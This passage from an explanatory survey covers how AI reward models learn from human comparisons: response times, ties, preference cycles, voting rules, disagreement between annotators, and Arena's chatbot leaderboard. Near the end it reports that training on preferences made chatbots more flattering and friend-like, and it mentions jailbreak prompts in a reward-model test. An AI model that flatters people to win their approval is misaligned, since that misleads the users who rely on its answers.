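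Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and times. In one experiment, randomly generated neural networks supplied the true rewards for 2,000 pairs. Adding response times cut the mean squared error of the estimated rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 when *a* was 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when *a* was 2.5. The researchers also used each reward model to choose between two new options and measured how much reward was lost through wrong choices. Adding response times reduced that loss by 14–20%, but the simpler formula without the correction reduced it about as much. The correction mainly improved the sizes of the scores.

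Another experiment used real prompts and images from the Pick-a-Pic data set, but an existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and the drift-diffusion formulas generated the answers and response times. The new loss again did best. These results show that the method works when people behave as the drift-diffusion model describes, but they don't test whether people do.

### Reading, length and distraction

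Response time is an imprecise measure of hesitation because it also depends on how long the text is, how fast the person reads and whether they are interrupted. In the interface experiment by Ou and colleagues, people probably spent most of the time reading and little of it deciding.

To deal with this, Sawarni and colleagues subtract a "non-decision time" for taking in the options from each response time. They prove that a small error in this figure has very little effect on the final scores. They also limit the influence of any single very long response time, which would reduce the damage from interruptions. Using the same non-decision time throughout is plausible for pictures, but with text it has to vary with the passage. An error of several seconds may be larger than the decision time left after the subtraction.

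*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator on texts of about the same length. If someone leaves the screen for ten minutes, that comparison becomes the slowest in its group, but the length of the delay has no further effect.

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B after 4 seconds and C to D after 9. ResponseRank treats the first preference as stronger, so it ranks the comparison A–B above C–D, and puts an "anchor" with a score of zero at the bottom. It then applies the Plackett–Luce model to the differences in reward. If the reward model puts A ahead of B by 2 and C ahead of D by 1, the probability of this ranking is

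*e*² / (*e*² + *e* + 1) × *e* / (*e* + 1) ≈ 0.49

If the two gaps were swapped, the probability would be only 0.22. Training therefore tends to widen the gap for the quicker answer, while the anchor pushes both gaps above zero so that the preferred item scores higher. For a group with one comparison, the formula reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated answers followed the drift-diffusion model, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of choices correctly with the groups and 69.9% without them, compared with 76.3% for Bradley–Terry.

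Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowd workers compared AI answers. Each pair of answers has four judgments, each with the time it took and a label for whether the preference was clear or slight. The researchers trained reward models on one judgment per pair and used different signals to rank the comparisons by strength of preference. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, and averaged the scores over 30 runs.

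| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength (clear or slight) | 53.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |

Only agreement between annotators clearly helped. The gain from stated strength was not statistically significant (*p* = .414). Response time did no better than a random order, and both did clearly worse than using no signal.

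Hesitation may still be informative despite this failure, because the recorded times covered the whole task, in which workers also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and wrote justifications. Grouping by annotator and text length cannot remove the time someone spent typing an explanation. A fairer test would record the moment of the choice separately.

ResponseRank did better when it used agreement as its signal, but that signal came from four people's judgments, while the Bradley–Terry model learned from one. A developer who has paid for four judgments could train a Bradley–Terry model on all of them, and the experiment does not show whether ResponseRank would still do better.

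### When a strong minority answers quickly

Response times could also show how strongly different people feel. Suppose 70% of labellers weakly prefer A, with a drift of 0.8, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of −3. A wins about 58% of the votes, so choices alone would put A first, but the average drift is −0.34, which favours B.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average drift from anonymous answers, even if each person answers only once. They convert each response time into a weight, give it a plus or minus sign depending on the choice, and average the results. They prove that this average approaches the true average drift as the number of answers grows. Dividing the average choice by the average time would not work here, because the result is positive and so still favours A.

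The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which the method estimates from the response times. If one person is less cautious than another, the method counts their quick answers as signs of strong preference and gives them too much weight. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

A test of the method used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The test compared each estimate with the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately, on a measure where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. The method scored about 0.998 and the choice-only model about 0.994, so timing helped, but there was little room for improvement. The choices also involved only a couple of numbers, so reading time was a smaller problem than it would be with chatbot answers.

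### What to do with a tie

Ties are too common to ignore. They made up 26% of the judgments in the MultiPref data that Kaufmann and colleagues used. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the ties, as the InstructGPT researchers had done, but they suggest that ties could instead be treated as signs of a very small preference.

Another simple treatment counts a tie as half a win for each item. This pulls the two scores together, which makes sense if people really find the items about equal. A third approach gives ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper proposed a version of Bradley–Terry in 1967 in which a person picks a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold, η:

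P(A wins) = σ(*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ − η)

P(B wins) = σ(*s*ᴮ − *s*ᴬ − η)

Here *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ are the latent scores, σ converts log-odds into a probability, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If η is 0.5, two items with equal scores tie 24% of the time. Items whose scores differ by 2 tie 11% of the time, and those whose scores differ by 4 tie 2% of the time.

Davidson's model of 1970 instead sets the chances of A winning, B winning and a tie in the ratio

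*w*ᴬ : *w*ᴮ : ν√(*w*ᴬ*w*ᴮ)

where *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ are the Bradley–Terry weights and ν controls how common ties are.

Whether dropping ties distorts the scores depends on which of the two models holds. The remaining answers still follow Bradley–Terry under Davidson's model, so the developer only loses information. Under Rao and Kupper's, they exaggerate the differences, and a true gap of 2 looks like a gap of about 2.4 when η is 0.5.

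Ties also affect how much people seem to disagree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one judge saw a tie where the other had a preference. If the interface had not allowed ties and the undecided judges had picked at random, half of those cases would have become contradictions, raising the total to about a third.

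None of these models can represent a pair that someone cannot compare. *CurmElo*, a paper on forced-choice rankings, sets out the usual requirement of *completeness*, which means that for any two items, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A. Both statements are true in a tie, but neither is true when a person has no settled preference. Latent scores always satisfy completeness, because any two numbers are equal or one is larger.

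If a person can't compare two summaries, recording the pair as a tie can introduce a contradiction. Fixing a typo in one summary won't make the two comparable, so the pair may be recorded as a tie both before and after the fix. The two versions of that summary must then have the same score, although the person plainly prefers the corrected one. Response time doesn't separate ties from pairs people can't compare, since people may hesitate over both, and both would have a drift near zero in the drift-diffusion model. The designer has to ask people which it is, for instance by offering "I don't know" as well as "equally good".

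### Asking the same person again

Asking people again later is a more direct way to find out how firm a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The chatbot had used stored information about the person for only one answer in each pair. People could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same.

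Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original answer | Same side three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The difference between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction, but with just 75 comparisons, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The comparisons also came from only ten people, so one or two erratic participants could have changed the figures noticeably.

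An agreement rate of 68% means that single answers are more reliable than it might seem. If a person has a lasting preference and each answer matches it with probability *p*, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.68

This gives *p* = 0.8, so even a reward model that captured everyone's lasting preferences perfectly would predict only 80% of their individual answers. The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that nobody changed their mind in the three days.

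The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" judgments for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one answer. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, while the same calculation for "much better" answers gives a ceiling of about 85%. Dropping the slight preferences gives cleaner data, but then nobody knows how the model does on the comparisons people found difficult, which were the majority.

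People may be more consistent when they describe AI outputs than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a scale that went up to 5, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and were never off by more than one point. But the sample is tiny, and a small change in a rating is less serious than choosing the other answer.

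### Going round in circles

A *preference cycle* occurs when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of latent scores can reproduce it, because A would have to score higher than itself.

A single cycle is weak evidence that a person's preferences are circular. Comparing three items in pairs allows eight patterns of answers and, according to *Measurements of Rationality*, six of them fit a consistent ranking. The other two are cycles, so someone who tosses a coin for each answer will produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

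Careful people produce them too. Suppose someone's true order is A, B, C, and each answer is right with probability *p*. A cycle appears if only the answer about A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The total probability is

*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)

With the 80% reliability estimated above, 16% of such triples would be cycles even though the person has a perfectly consistent order.

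The psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence for real cycles in 1969, using gambles designed to produce them. He expected people to ignore small differences on one feature and decide by another. Suppose A offers a 30% chance of $50, B a 35% chance of $45, and C a 40% chance of $40. A person who ignores differences of five percentage points will go by the prize, choosing A over B and B over C. But the chances for A and C differ by ten points, which is enough for the person to notice and choose C over A.

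Tversky reported that some people systematically made circular choices. Because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, he defined preference in terms of probabilities. His test was *weak stochastic transitivity*: if someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should pick A over C at least half the time.

The finding stayed controversial because a person can fail this test without having a circular preference. Suppose someone's order is A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A another third, and C-A-B the rest. They will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and will pick B over C and C over A just as often. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) points out that Tversky's analysis did not allow for differences in people's true orders. *Risky decision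 making* adds that a mixture of consistent orders could have produced the data he read as circular, and that several attempts to replicate his pattern failed.

A stricter test allows for such mixtures. Any single order can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200%, however often a person switches between orders. All three can be about 67%, but three results of 70% would be evidence of a circular preference.

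*Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reviewed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences was lacking. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (Ranyard and Taylor), using six replications of Tversky's task, found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways that a model of people comparing gambles feature by feature could predict. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because someone who switches between consistent rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. Lasting circular preferences are probably uncommon, though carefully designed options may produce them in some people.

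Violations of *strong stochastic transitivity* may be a bigger problem for statistical models than cycles. Bradley–Terry and the simple version of Thurstone's model both imply this rule. If A beats B in 70% of answers and B beats C in 70%, then A must beat C in at least 70%. A result of 60% would break the rule without creating a cycle. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found little evidence against the weak rule, which only excludes cycles, but plenty against the strong one. A model can therefore put three items in the right order and still misjudge how strongly people prefer one to another.

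In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), AI judges comparing long answers to questions produced cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random error could account for all three rates, since a judge that followed a consistent order in 81% of comparisons would produce cycles at about the highest of them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes language models' cycles to a mix of several consistent orders, which is also how critics explained the cycles of Tversky's participants.

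Developers who find cycles in preference data have to decide what to do with them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, looks for clusters of contradictory labels and near ties, and directs more annotation effort there. It corrects the labels or gives them less weight when a cycle conflicts with a trusted reward model. This is reasonable if the cycle came from a careless click, but if it came from people who ranked the answers by different standards, the correction removes a real disagreement from the data.

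Repeating the questions helps to separate accidental cycles from real ones. If each answer is 80% reliable, asking one person about each of the three pairs five times and taking the majority answer for each pair would cut the rate of accidental cycles from 16% to about 5%. The repeats need to be far enough apart that the person doesn't remember the earlier answer.

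## Whose ranking is learned when people disagree?

People's answers can contradict each other because they share one ranking but sometimes misjudge it (*error*), or because they have different rankings (*disagreement*). Asking more people reduces error, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce disagreement. Even a developer who knows exactly how people disagree has to decide whose preferences the AI system should follow.

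### Telling error from disagreement

Pooled votes may look the same in both cases. Suppose people compare six summaries, A to F, two at a time. For every pair, 60% of the votes go to the summary that comes earlier in the alphabet. At least three different crowds would vote this way:

- *One order, with errors*: everyone thinks A is best and F is worst, but each answer is right only 60% of the time.
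- *Two camps*: 60% of people rank the summaries from A to F, 40% rank them from F to A, and nobody makes mistakes.
- *Ten groups*: ten groups of equal size hold ten different orders, and nobody makes mistakes.

The two-camp and ten-group crowds come from Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, points out that a Bradley–Terry model gives both crowds the same ranking. The difference between the crowds shows only when the same person answers more than one question.

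| Crowd | Same answer when asked again | Answers on A–B and B–C both follow the alphabet or both reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| One order, with errors | 52% | 52% |
| Two camps | 100% | 100% |
| Ten groups | 100% | 40% |

To tell these crowds apart, researchers therefore have to repeat some questions and record who gave each answer. Many data sets lack this information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings of AI answers, at first gave only the average of five annotators' scores, though a later version includes each person's. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only data with at least two annotators per response, so that it can estimate disagreement. But a single answer from each person doesn't show whether that person would answer the same way again.

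Consistent answers can also be wrong. Someone who believes Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will give that answer every time. Repeating a question separates random mistakes from settled views, but only an answer key can show that a settled view is mistaken.

A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model can have causes other than disagreement between people. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.8 million public votes on chatbots and finds that closely related models beat each other by wider margins than their scores predict. Differences in taste between voters could cause this, but so could the similarity of the two answers in a comparison, and the votes are not enough to separate the two explanations.

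### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Suppose 51 of 100 people rank three summaries A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. Everyone is careful and consistent. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, but B wins under Borda's rule, with 149 points against 102 for A and 49 for C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair also puts B first.

| Pair | Actual share of votes | Share predicted by the fitted model |
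|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that A will lose to B two times in three, although a majority prefers A. It gives each summary only one score, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning follows the Borda count in general. They define an option's Borda count as its average chance of winning against the other options, which is 74.5% for B, 51% for A and 24.5% for C. The result holds because Bradley–Terry and Borda both rank the options by number of wins when people compare every pair equally often.

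The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give each option any score. Uneven sampling can change the winner. In the example, A would come first if the developer asked people to compare A and B more than roughly 25 times as often as each of the other two pairs. A developer who pools votes to train a reward model has therefore chosen something close to a voting rule, and which pairs the developer asks about is part of that rule.

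### The case for each winner

The case for A is that a majority prefers it to each alternative. If the developer chose B, the 51 people who prefer A to B could object that they outnumber the other 49. B's win under Borda's rule also depends on C being on the list, whereas A's majority over B does not.

The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank A last. Choosing B instead of A moves 51 people down one place and 49 people up two. But a ranking does not measure how much people like each option. The 51 may love A and dislike both B and C, while the 49 may hardly care which option they get. A would then do more good overall, even though the rankings would be the same.

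Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by their average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten, the average user gains 1.2 units, but majority rule and Borda's rule both choose the answer that leaves the grants out.

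Asking people how strongly they feel might help, but one person's 9 out of 10 may be another's 7. People who know that strong feelings count for more also have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda's rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If at least 48 of A's 51 supporters put B last instead of second, B's total falls to 101 or less and A wins with 102. In a pairwise task, they could do the same by choosing C whenever it appeared against B. This works only if many people do it, so an organised group is a bigger risk than a single annotator.

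### What Arrow's theorem forbids

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a result about the limits of any rule that combines people's rankings. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. *Arrow's theorem* states that no rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
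- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Borda's rule breaks the condition about pairs, since removing C reverses the order of A and B. Majority votes on each pair meet all three conditions, but they may not produce a ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The theorem applies to rules that have to handle every possible set of rankings. Many sets cause no trouble, so a group ranking need not be arbitrary. In the example, the majorities give a clear order of A, B, C. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that measure how much people care in a way that can be compared between people, or methods that give different people different answers.

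The condition about pairs is also much less appealing when people share one true order and differ only by mistake, because votes on C are then evidence about A and B. In the same way, two chess players' results against other opponents help to predict a game between them.

### Conditions that reward models break

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked reward-model fitting against two conditions of this kind, which voting theorists call axioms. *Pareto optimality* is the condition about unanimous preferences. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority votes on all pairs form a ranking, and the model can represent that ranking, the method returns it. The Bradley–Terry fit violates majority consistency in the 51–49 example, because the majority ranking is A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C.

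The fit in the example satisfies Pareto optimality, since everyone prefers B to C and the fit ranks B above C. But a reward model can violate even this condition, because it calculates its scores from features of the text and so can't score each answer independently. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of features and is fitted with Bradley–Terry or any of many similar losses.

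Their proof can be illustrated with three summaries scored for length and accuracy, where zero is only a reference point. A has length 2 and accuracy 1, B has length 1 and accuracy 1, and C has zero for both. Sixty people care mostly about accuracy but also slightly prefer longer summaries, so they rank A, B, C. Forty people care only about brevity, so they rank C, B, A. Every pair splits 60 to 40, so the best fit puts the same gap between A and B as between B and C. Length alone produces equal gaps, so the fit gives accuracy a weight of zero.

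Suppose each summary also has a near-copy, and the copy of C is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than the original. All 100 people prefer this copy to C, 60 for its accuracy and 40 for its brevity. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they hardly change the weights. The model still gives longer summaries higher scores and gives accuracy almost no weight, so it scores the copy below C. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof, but the result still holds after correcting it.

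A more flexible model does not guarantee Pareto optimality. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that it can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. They also showed that, for weighted sums, it holds under suitable assumptions if the differences between compared answers are spread evenly across all directions and are always the same size. Real data sets are unlikely to meet these conditions, and majority consistency can fail even when they do.

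These proofs show that violations are possible, but not that they are common. With many raters, unanimous preferences are rare anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because an answer that does better on all of them could still get a lower score.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes, as far as the features allow, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. In the 51–49 example, it would choose A if the features allowed the majority order. But it requires the majority preference for each pair, which is hard to estimate when only one annotator has judged the pair. It also determines only the order of the scores, but RLHF also uses the gaps between them.

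### A shortlist that leaves people out

Even a reasonable overall ranking can serve a large minority badly. In the two-camp crowd, Bradley–Terry ranks A, B and C highest, but these are the three summaries liked least by the 40% who prefer the reverse order. In the ten-group crowd, the same top three includes each person's favourite.

Haghtalab and colleagues measure this with *local stability*. A shortlist of *k* options is stable unless more than 1/*k* of people prefer the same outside option to everything on it. In the two-camp crowd, the shortlist of A, B and C is not stable, because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer F to all three.

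They also ran a simulation based on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. They assumed that users' preferences cluster around the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When users within each cluster were very similar, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five were unstable. With more variation, only the top five was unstable, and with a lot of variation, every shortlist was stable. The new methods gave stable shortlists throughout. Because the researchers had to assume how users cluster, the simulation does not show how often real users lose out.

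The new methods have drawbacks too. They choose each person's questions based on earlier answers, so a developer cannot simply apply them to votes already collected. The mathematical guarantee is also far weaker than the simulated results. It allows more than 16/*k* of people to prefer an outside option, so it guarantees nothing for a shortlist of 16 or fewer. A high place also no longer means broad approval, since F could come second even if 60% of people rank it last.

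### How much people differ

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's judgments to their backgrounds and stated values. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, rating the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about the importance of value alignment, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

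*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of the same people and showed them what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave. Nearly half edited the text when given the chance, but 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Single judgments were less stable. When people rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, the conversation they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between people must therefore be noise.

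A larger study found wide differences within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four answers, some written to reflect opposing values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, most people clustered around a balanced position, but substantial numbers leaned toward each side. Each person's position on a value scale was based on only about seven choices, so some of this spread would have appeared by chance even if everyone had the same values.

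The same study found that when 21 language models answered the prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from one model included none that reflected traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. No voting rule can fix this problem, because people can't vote for an answer they never see. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons. The approach makes disagreements easier to find, but the developer then has to decide what to do about them.

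### A few underlying rankings

A system can learn several rankings instead of one and estimate how closely each person follows each of them. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring Users’ Preferences from Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons*, call this *crowdranking*. They assume that each person's scores are a mixture of a few underlying sets of scores, so one person may be 70% like the first set and 30% like the second. A program learns the sets from the crowd's answers, then uses a new person's answers to estimate their mixture.

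This can save many questions. In the 51–49 example, one question about A and B would show which of the two rankings a person holds. In general, if the crowd is large enough, the number of questions needed per person grows with the number of underlying rankings times the logarithm of the number of items.

Yi and colleagues tested the method on 500 pictures of handbags. They had 200 Mechanical Turk workers compare 100 pairs each, then predicted the favourites of ten students. The predicted top 25 included an average of 5.3 of a student's actual top 25 after ten comparisons from her, and 10.1 after 30. A random list would include 1.25 on average. An existing method did almost as well, with 4.9 and 9.8.

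To find careless workers, the researchers repeated eight pairs. Only 76 of the 200 workers gave the same answer both times on more than 75% of them, and the paper calls the rest "spammers". This seems too harsh, because someone whose answers match a lasting preference 80% of the time would pass only about 22% of the time. The test may have removed many people who were paying attention but found the handbags hard to choose between.

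A person with unusual taste is also a problem for crowdranking. If nobody in the crowd shares that taste, no mixture of the learned rankings will fit the person, and a few answers are not enough to reveal the mismatch.

### A prediction for each person

A developer can train a model to predict each person's preferences separately. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, used such predictions to help small groups find common ground on public questions. People wrote their opinions, and a language model drafted statements for the whole group. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The members themselves then ranked a selection of the drafts, and a voting rule chose the winner.

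Separate predictions keep the disagreement visible, but a group that needs one statement still needs a voting rule. The Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, which picks the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one, so it would choose A in the 51–49 example.

If a chatbot can adapt its answers to each person, people don't have to agree on a single ranking. In their follow-up, Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by training a pooled chatbot on everyone's PRISM ratings and a personalised one that also learned a representation of each person. After seeing one response from each of four chatbots, people chose the personalised one 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised one only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Both did clearly better than a chatbot without this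 training, so most of the benefit came from the pooled data. The researchers used a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might make better use of personal data.

Training on people's preferences also made the chatbots more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. People rewarded both traits in the short term, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. Personalisation doesn't solve this, because a chatbot that learns someone's preferences also learns their preference for flattery.

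Predicting individuals is also hard. Given a person's profile and the four conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet its rankings gave the four chatbots nearly the same overall scores as people's rankings did. Simulated voters may therefore be good enough to estimate an average while still misrepresenting most individuals.

### Reporting the spread

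Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μᴬ − μᴮ) / √(σᴬ² + σᴮ²))

where Φ is the area under the bell curve, as in Thurstone's model. The difference is that each answer has its own spread. A developer can then look for answers that divide people, or choose cautiously by comparing the low ends of the ranges. In the 51–49 example, caution favours B, because nobody ranks it last.

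The researchers tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer when the prompt was a *jailbreak*, one designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. They also measured how often it agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
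|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end nearly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with a single score, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. Using the range's average made the model worse on both measures, so the range alone did not help.

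Caution works well for harmful answers because they deserve a low score even if they are helpful. On matters of taste, caution gives a small minority almost a veto and may favour bland answers that nobody dislikes. A wide range of scores can also come from error, since people answer inconsistently when two options are hard to judge. Without repeating questions to the same people, the developer cannot tell whether a low score reflects a minority's firm objection or a few careless clicks.

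## How well do crowd votes rank AI systems?

A single ranking can hide wide disagreement, but people choosing an AI model often want one. The most influential ranking comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors vote on models' answers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) observed that people were using its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

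A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before clicking one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count.

The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes its move from the research collective that ran it to its own address, lmarena.ai. The project later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models, with 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The company also runs leaderboards for images, video, web search and code, and in June it counted more than 82 million votes across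 the platform.

### From votes to ranks

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and stretches the latent scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. With that lead, it should win about 51% of comparisons between the two. It was 34 points ahead of the fifteenth model, which it should beat only about 55% of the time. These percentages count a tie as half a win for each model.

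Close scores are hard to separate. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, though most have more (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). With 1,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points. Arena therefore reports each model's position along with a "rank spread" based on which models' confidence intervals overlap.

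*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source scoring program, comes with a 2025 example that includes ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, with a score of 1,124 and an interval (1,118 to 1,131) above all the others. An earlier preview version came second with 1,098, but its interval (1,082 to 1,114) overlapped with those of four models below it, so it could rank anywhere from second to sixth.

Arena also has to correct for uneven sampling, because it shows new and leading models more often than others. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a correction introduced in July 2025 that gives less weight to votes on frequent match-ups. Arena states that this keeps the scores unbiased however it samples the models. This claim is too strong, because the weights don't adjust for who was voting at the time or what they were asking.

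The company also cleans the data before fitting the scores. In July 2025, it removed about 10% of votes because they came from very common prompts, and just under 4% because the visitor had tried to make a model reveal its identity. Two months later, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons partway through. These votes showed two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the scoring formula.

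### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena handles writing style in the same way. A model may win votes because its answers are longer or better laid out, even if their content is no better. LMSYS (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In simplified form,

log-odds that A beats B = *s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ + Σ *b* × (difference in each feature)

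The program estimates the effects of style, *b*, together with the models' scores. It can separate the two because the style of each model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. For example, if a model that usually writes less than its opponent wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the estimated effect of length goes up.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a log-odds of 0.41, and A usually writes longer answers. If the usual difference in length accounts for 0.30 of that, everything else accounts for 0.11, and A should win about 53% of votes when the answers are equally long.

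Arena reported that the adjustment moved two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models on the 2024 leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place on hard prompts.

Style control can also distort the ranking. A long answer may be padded, or it may cover something the other one missed, and counting words cannot distinguish the two. If thorough answers tend to be longer, style control removes some of the credit they deserve. The effects of style also vary between tasks. In August 2025, Arena found that style had a different influence on web-search answers, so it went back to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model for that leaderboard.

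### Voters who became harder to please

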